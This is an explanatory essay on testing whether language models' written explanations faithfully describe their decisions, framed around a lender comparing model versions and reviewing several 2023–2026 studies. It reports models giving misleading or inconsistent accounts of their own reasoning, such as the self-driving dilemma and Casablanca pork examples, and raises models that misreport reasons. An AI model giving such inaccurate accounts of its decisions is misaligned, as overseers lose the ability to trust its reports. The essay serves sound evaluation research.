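If the lender replaced its scoring model with a language model, the reviewer could ask it for the reasons behind a decision and get a paragraph instead of a bar chart. The paragraph would probably read well whichever version of the model wrote it, and whether or not it accurately described how the model made the decision.

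Prose also makes two versions harder to compare, because the reviewer can't subtract one paragraph from another as she can with attributions. The paragraphs may differ only in wording, and a language model can produce different ones about the same decision if someone asks twice. Retraining also changes the explainer, because the same model makes the decisions and explains them. If the engineers accidentally trained it to stop mentioning postcode, its explanations would leave postcode out even if it still affected the decisions.

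The lender can still check whether the paragraph helps a reader predict the model's other decisions. A second language model can serve as that reader, which lets researchers test far more explanations than they could with people.

### An observer with and without the explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to 18 language models, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The test uses yes-or-no questions in plain English, adapted from seven public datasets. Six of the datasets cover subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing, and the seventh contains moral dilemmas for a self-driving car. The test has five steps.

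1. A model answers a question about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset. Outside the moral dilemmas, it differs from the original in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. An observer, also a language model, sees the original case and answer and predicts what the first model will answer about the similar case.
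4. The observer makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The first model answers the question about the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five observers. They calculated

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it,

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation).

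The normalised gain is the net share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent. The explanations removed 9.55 of the 27.5 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 34.7 per cent.

Observers predicted the behaviour of all 18 models better with explanations. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0 to 36.5 per cent when normalised. The smallest models' explanations helped least, but among the proprietary models the gain had no clear relationship with size. The subject mattered more than size, with an average normalised gain of 42.8 per cent for diabetes and only 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, one mid-sized model's explanations made the observers' predictions clearly worse.

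Some explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations met this definition, with the highest rates among the smallest models. Some of these explanations may not have misled anyone, because the cases may have been hard to predict and the definition doesn't require any observer to have been right before reading the explanation.

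Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model has special knowledge of its own decisions. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. The drop was statistically reliable in all five families, and they take it as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the substitute explanations still produced 88 to 95 per cent of the original gain.

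*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar pattern for questions about short passages of text. Step-by-step reasoning by Llama 3 raised an observer's accuracy in predicting Llama 3's answers by 24.0 percentage points, and its accuracy in predicting other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the task that any competent writer could supply. That may be enough to predict a single model, but it helps the lender's reviewer less. General knowledge about loans is the same before and after the retraining, so she can't use it to learn what the retraining changed.

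### The same accuracy, judged by different standards

In an earlier study, *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions of this kind, then asked crowd workers which answer, if any, the explanation implied.

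They define an explanation's precision as the share of its implied answers that the model actually gave. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision averaged about 80 per cent, which they considered low. For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, explaining that people there seldom eat pork. It then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there.

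| | Chen and colleagues | Mayne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Crowd workers | Five language models |
| Related cases | Questions by language models | Similar cases from real datasets |
| Cases where the explanation implies no answer | Left out | Included |
| Comparison without an explanation | None | Same observers |
| Predictions correct with an explanation | About 80% | 70–82% |

The accuracy figures in the last row are similar, although the two studies used different models and tasks. The main difference is that Chen and colleagues measured how far the explanations fell short of perfect precision, while Mayne and colleagues measured how much they improved on no explanation. Without a baseline, Chen and colleagues could not tell whether their explanations had helped. A gain over no explanation doesn't show that an explanation is safe to rely on, because an observer can benefit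 from it and still be wrong one time in five.

Chen and colleagues also found almost no relationship between precision and plausibility. They asked people to rate how convincing different explanations of the same question were, and the correlation between those ratings and precision was 0.012. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain this, because different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.388. The lender's reviewer would therefore be unwise to trust one version's explanation over the other's because she found it more convincing.

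### Testing an explanation claim by claim

The lender could instead keep its scoring model and have a language model turn the charts into prose, but better writing alone may add little. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a plain sentence that quoted the most influential part of a passage raised the observer's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the attribution results more fluently, the gain was only about two points.

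Checking the claims in an explanation can help more. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, had a language model explain the decisions of agents that play Crafter, a game about gathering resources and making tools. Their method splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent. If one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it was interested in iron, the method removes the iron from the scene and runs the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the method deletes or rewrites the claim.

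To score a finished explanation, the researchers have another language model derive five predictions from it. Each prediction specifies a change to the scene and the action the agent should then take. The researchers run the agent and count how many predictions come true. They tested 41 scenarios with three agents that had learned different priorities.

| Explanation | Predictions correct | Fluency (0 to 1) |
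|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of raw explanation outputs | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model without explanation tools | 14% | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, claims untested | 17% | 0.99 |
| The same, after general reflection on the draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| The same, after tests of individual claims | 46% | 0.97 |

The fluency ratings, which also came from a language model, would not have helped identify the best explanation. Asking the model that wrote the explanations to reconsider its draft didn't help either. Only the tests against the agent made a clear difference, and even then more than half of the predictions failed.

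The score measures precision, so an explanation can do well with a few safe claims. An explanation that says the lender's model refuses applicants with no income might be perfectly precise, but the reviewer would learn nothing from it about postcode. A good explanation also needs coverage, which means it applies to much of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues measured something close to coverage, which they called generality, by the variety of questions an explanation could answer. Generality had almost no correlation with precision.

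Kim and colleagues supplement their score with a language model's rating of how informative each explanation is, but that rating doesn't measure coverage directly. They acknowledge that a fixed set of test scenes would be a useful addition. It would also address the concern that their method may have an advantage on this test, since the method and the scoring both work by editing a scene and running the agent.

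*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) shows how the benefit depends on what the checker can detect. The study used complete records from 307 patients and a model that predicted whether mild cognitive impairment would progress to Alzheimer's disease within three years. Kamalov hid some medical test results, had language models write reports on the predictions, then restored the results to see what changed.

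The reports often stated whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction. Before verification, only 27 to 41 per cent of these statements were correct, so a clinician would have been right more often by assuming the opposite. Checking the statements against the predictive model raised accuracy to 69 per cent for open-weight language models and 99.9 per cent for a proprietary one. But the checker missed most errors about whether a test result had raised or lowered the predicted risk, and verification did not reduce them.

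Errors in the attributions also carried over into the written reports. The attribution method gave 12 to 23 per cent of the total credit to tests whose results the model had never received. The more credit it gave these tests, the more often the reports cited them as evidence. A language model that writes up the lender's charts could likewise confidently repeat an error in one of the bars.

### When the explained model changes

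Kim and colleagues also tested explanations before and after a real intervention. They used models trained on three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending. They scored whether each explanation correctly predicted if an edit would raise or lower the model's output, which guessing would get right half the time.

A language model scored 0.74 without using the trained models, slightly better than the claim-testing method, which scored 0.70. It could do this because the trained models had mostly learned patterns that general knowledge would suggest, such as high glucose indicating diabetes.

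The researchers then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models. In the credit data, that feature was the loan amount. The claim-testing method then scored 0.71, almost the same as before. The language model that relied on general knowledge fell to 0.60 according to the results table, or 0.68 according to the text. Its score on reoffending dropped from 0.78 to 0.54, close to guessing.

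The experiment used only 12 questions per dataset, and removing a feature may have changed the models in other ways. Still, it shows a serious risk for before-and-after displays. A language model that describes what a sensible lender would do may happen to describe the old version correctly, then give much the same account of the new one. The reviewer would then read two plausible paragraphs with no sign that anything had changed.

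### Machine observers and human readers

Neither Mayne and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested their explanations on people. Chen and colleagues give some reason to think that a machine can stand in for a human reader. On the factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers about which answer an explanation implied almost as well as the workers agreed with each other (0.486 versus 0.504, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But those workers had passed an entrance test and were following detailed rules for judging what an explanation implied, not predicting the model's answers with and without help.

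Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question. They compared the students' predictions with a machine observer's on the same questions.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
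| People's accuracy | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| People's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Machine's agreement with people | 60.1% | 59.1% |

People became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Hong and Roth list 100 questions for each of seven kinds, so the gain in accuracy is about 14 answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Their abstract overstates the human result by describing consistent improvement for both people and machines. The machine also agreed poorly with people, given that two readers tossing coins would agree half the time.

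On the full set of questions, the machines appeared to gain far more than people did. Accuracy rose by an average of about 30 percentage points for a weaker observer (GPT-3.5) and about 15 for a stronger one (GPT-4.1). However, the machines could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose.

This rule inflated the machines' gains. When the weaker observer predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written, step-by-step explanations raised its accuracy from 47.6 to 80.7 per cent. But the observer also attempted 91.4 per cent of the questions instead of 56.6, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 per cent. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33. People's accuracy on the same kind of question rose from 46 to 47 per cent.

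So scoring explains part of the gap between people and machines, but probably not all of it. Machines also start with different biases from people. When the first model's answer stayed the same, the machine observers used by Mayne and colleagues wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases without an explanation, and in 12 to 20 per cent with one. Many of Hong and Roth's participants assumed that similar questions would get the same answer. An explanation that stops a machine from predicting too much change does not help people who already predict too little.

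The size of the gain also depends on which model is the observer. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the observer with the lowest initial accuracy gained 11.9 percentage points and the one with the highest gained 4.8. A weak observer may benefit from information that a stronger one already has. It's unclear where a loan reviewer would fall on this scale, since she may know more than the observer about lending but less about language models.

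Participants' written comments suggest when explanations do help. Participants tended to succeed when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. They had trouble when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. A persuasive detail also sometimes led them to abandon a correct guess. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and took it to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous.

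Machine observers are still useful for screening explanations. If several capable observers can't extract any predictive information from an explanation, a hurried reviewer is unlikely to. If an explanation improves the observers' predictions, it contains predictive information, but a trial with people is needed to find out whether they can use it.

### Explanations from successive versions of a language model

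A language model's written explanations can become more or less informative during training. Mayne and colleagues examined this with Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish copies from different stages of training. The normalised gain stayed level or fell during the early stages, when a model learns from large amounts of text. It generally rose during the later stages, when the model learns to act as an assistant and solve problems, and reached 34.3 per cent for the final version of the largest reasoning model. But one later stage, which trained models to answer without extended reasoning, reduced it.

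These results come from a single model family, so other models may develop differently. But they show that two versions of a model can differ in how faithfully they explain their decisions. A reviewer comparing their explanations could therefore mistake a better account of the same decision process for a change in the process. Running the observer test on each version would at least show whether one version's explanations were more informative.

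The effect of the explanation's form also varies between studies. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, step-by-step reasoning helped an observer far more than short explanations that the models wrote after answering. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues instead found that the explanation addressed to the user was more informative than the reasoning before it, perhaps because the reasoning was more than five times as long. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference.

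Written reasoning often contains predictive information, but the amount varies with the task and the training, and a result for one model version may not hold for the next. Current evidence therefore doesn't support treating written reasoning as generally reliable or generally worthless. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open whether the explanations would remain informative if a model had one.

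A more direct approach is to describe the difference between two versions instead of explaining each one separately. Researchers use the term "model diffing" for comparisons of the versions' behaviour or internal features. Engineers could adapt the claim-by-claim method to check such a description. For example, they can test a claim that the lender's new version gives less weight to postcode by running both versions on applicants like Ana and Ben.

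They should also check whether the describer can identify changes they have made themselves, and whether it reports no meaningful change between two versions that differ only by chance. Otherwise they could not tell whether it would produce a convincing story about any pair of models. Even if the describer passed, the lender would still have to test whether it helps reviewers.
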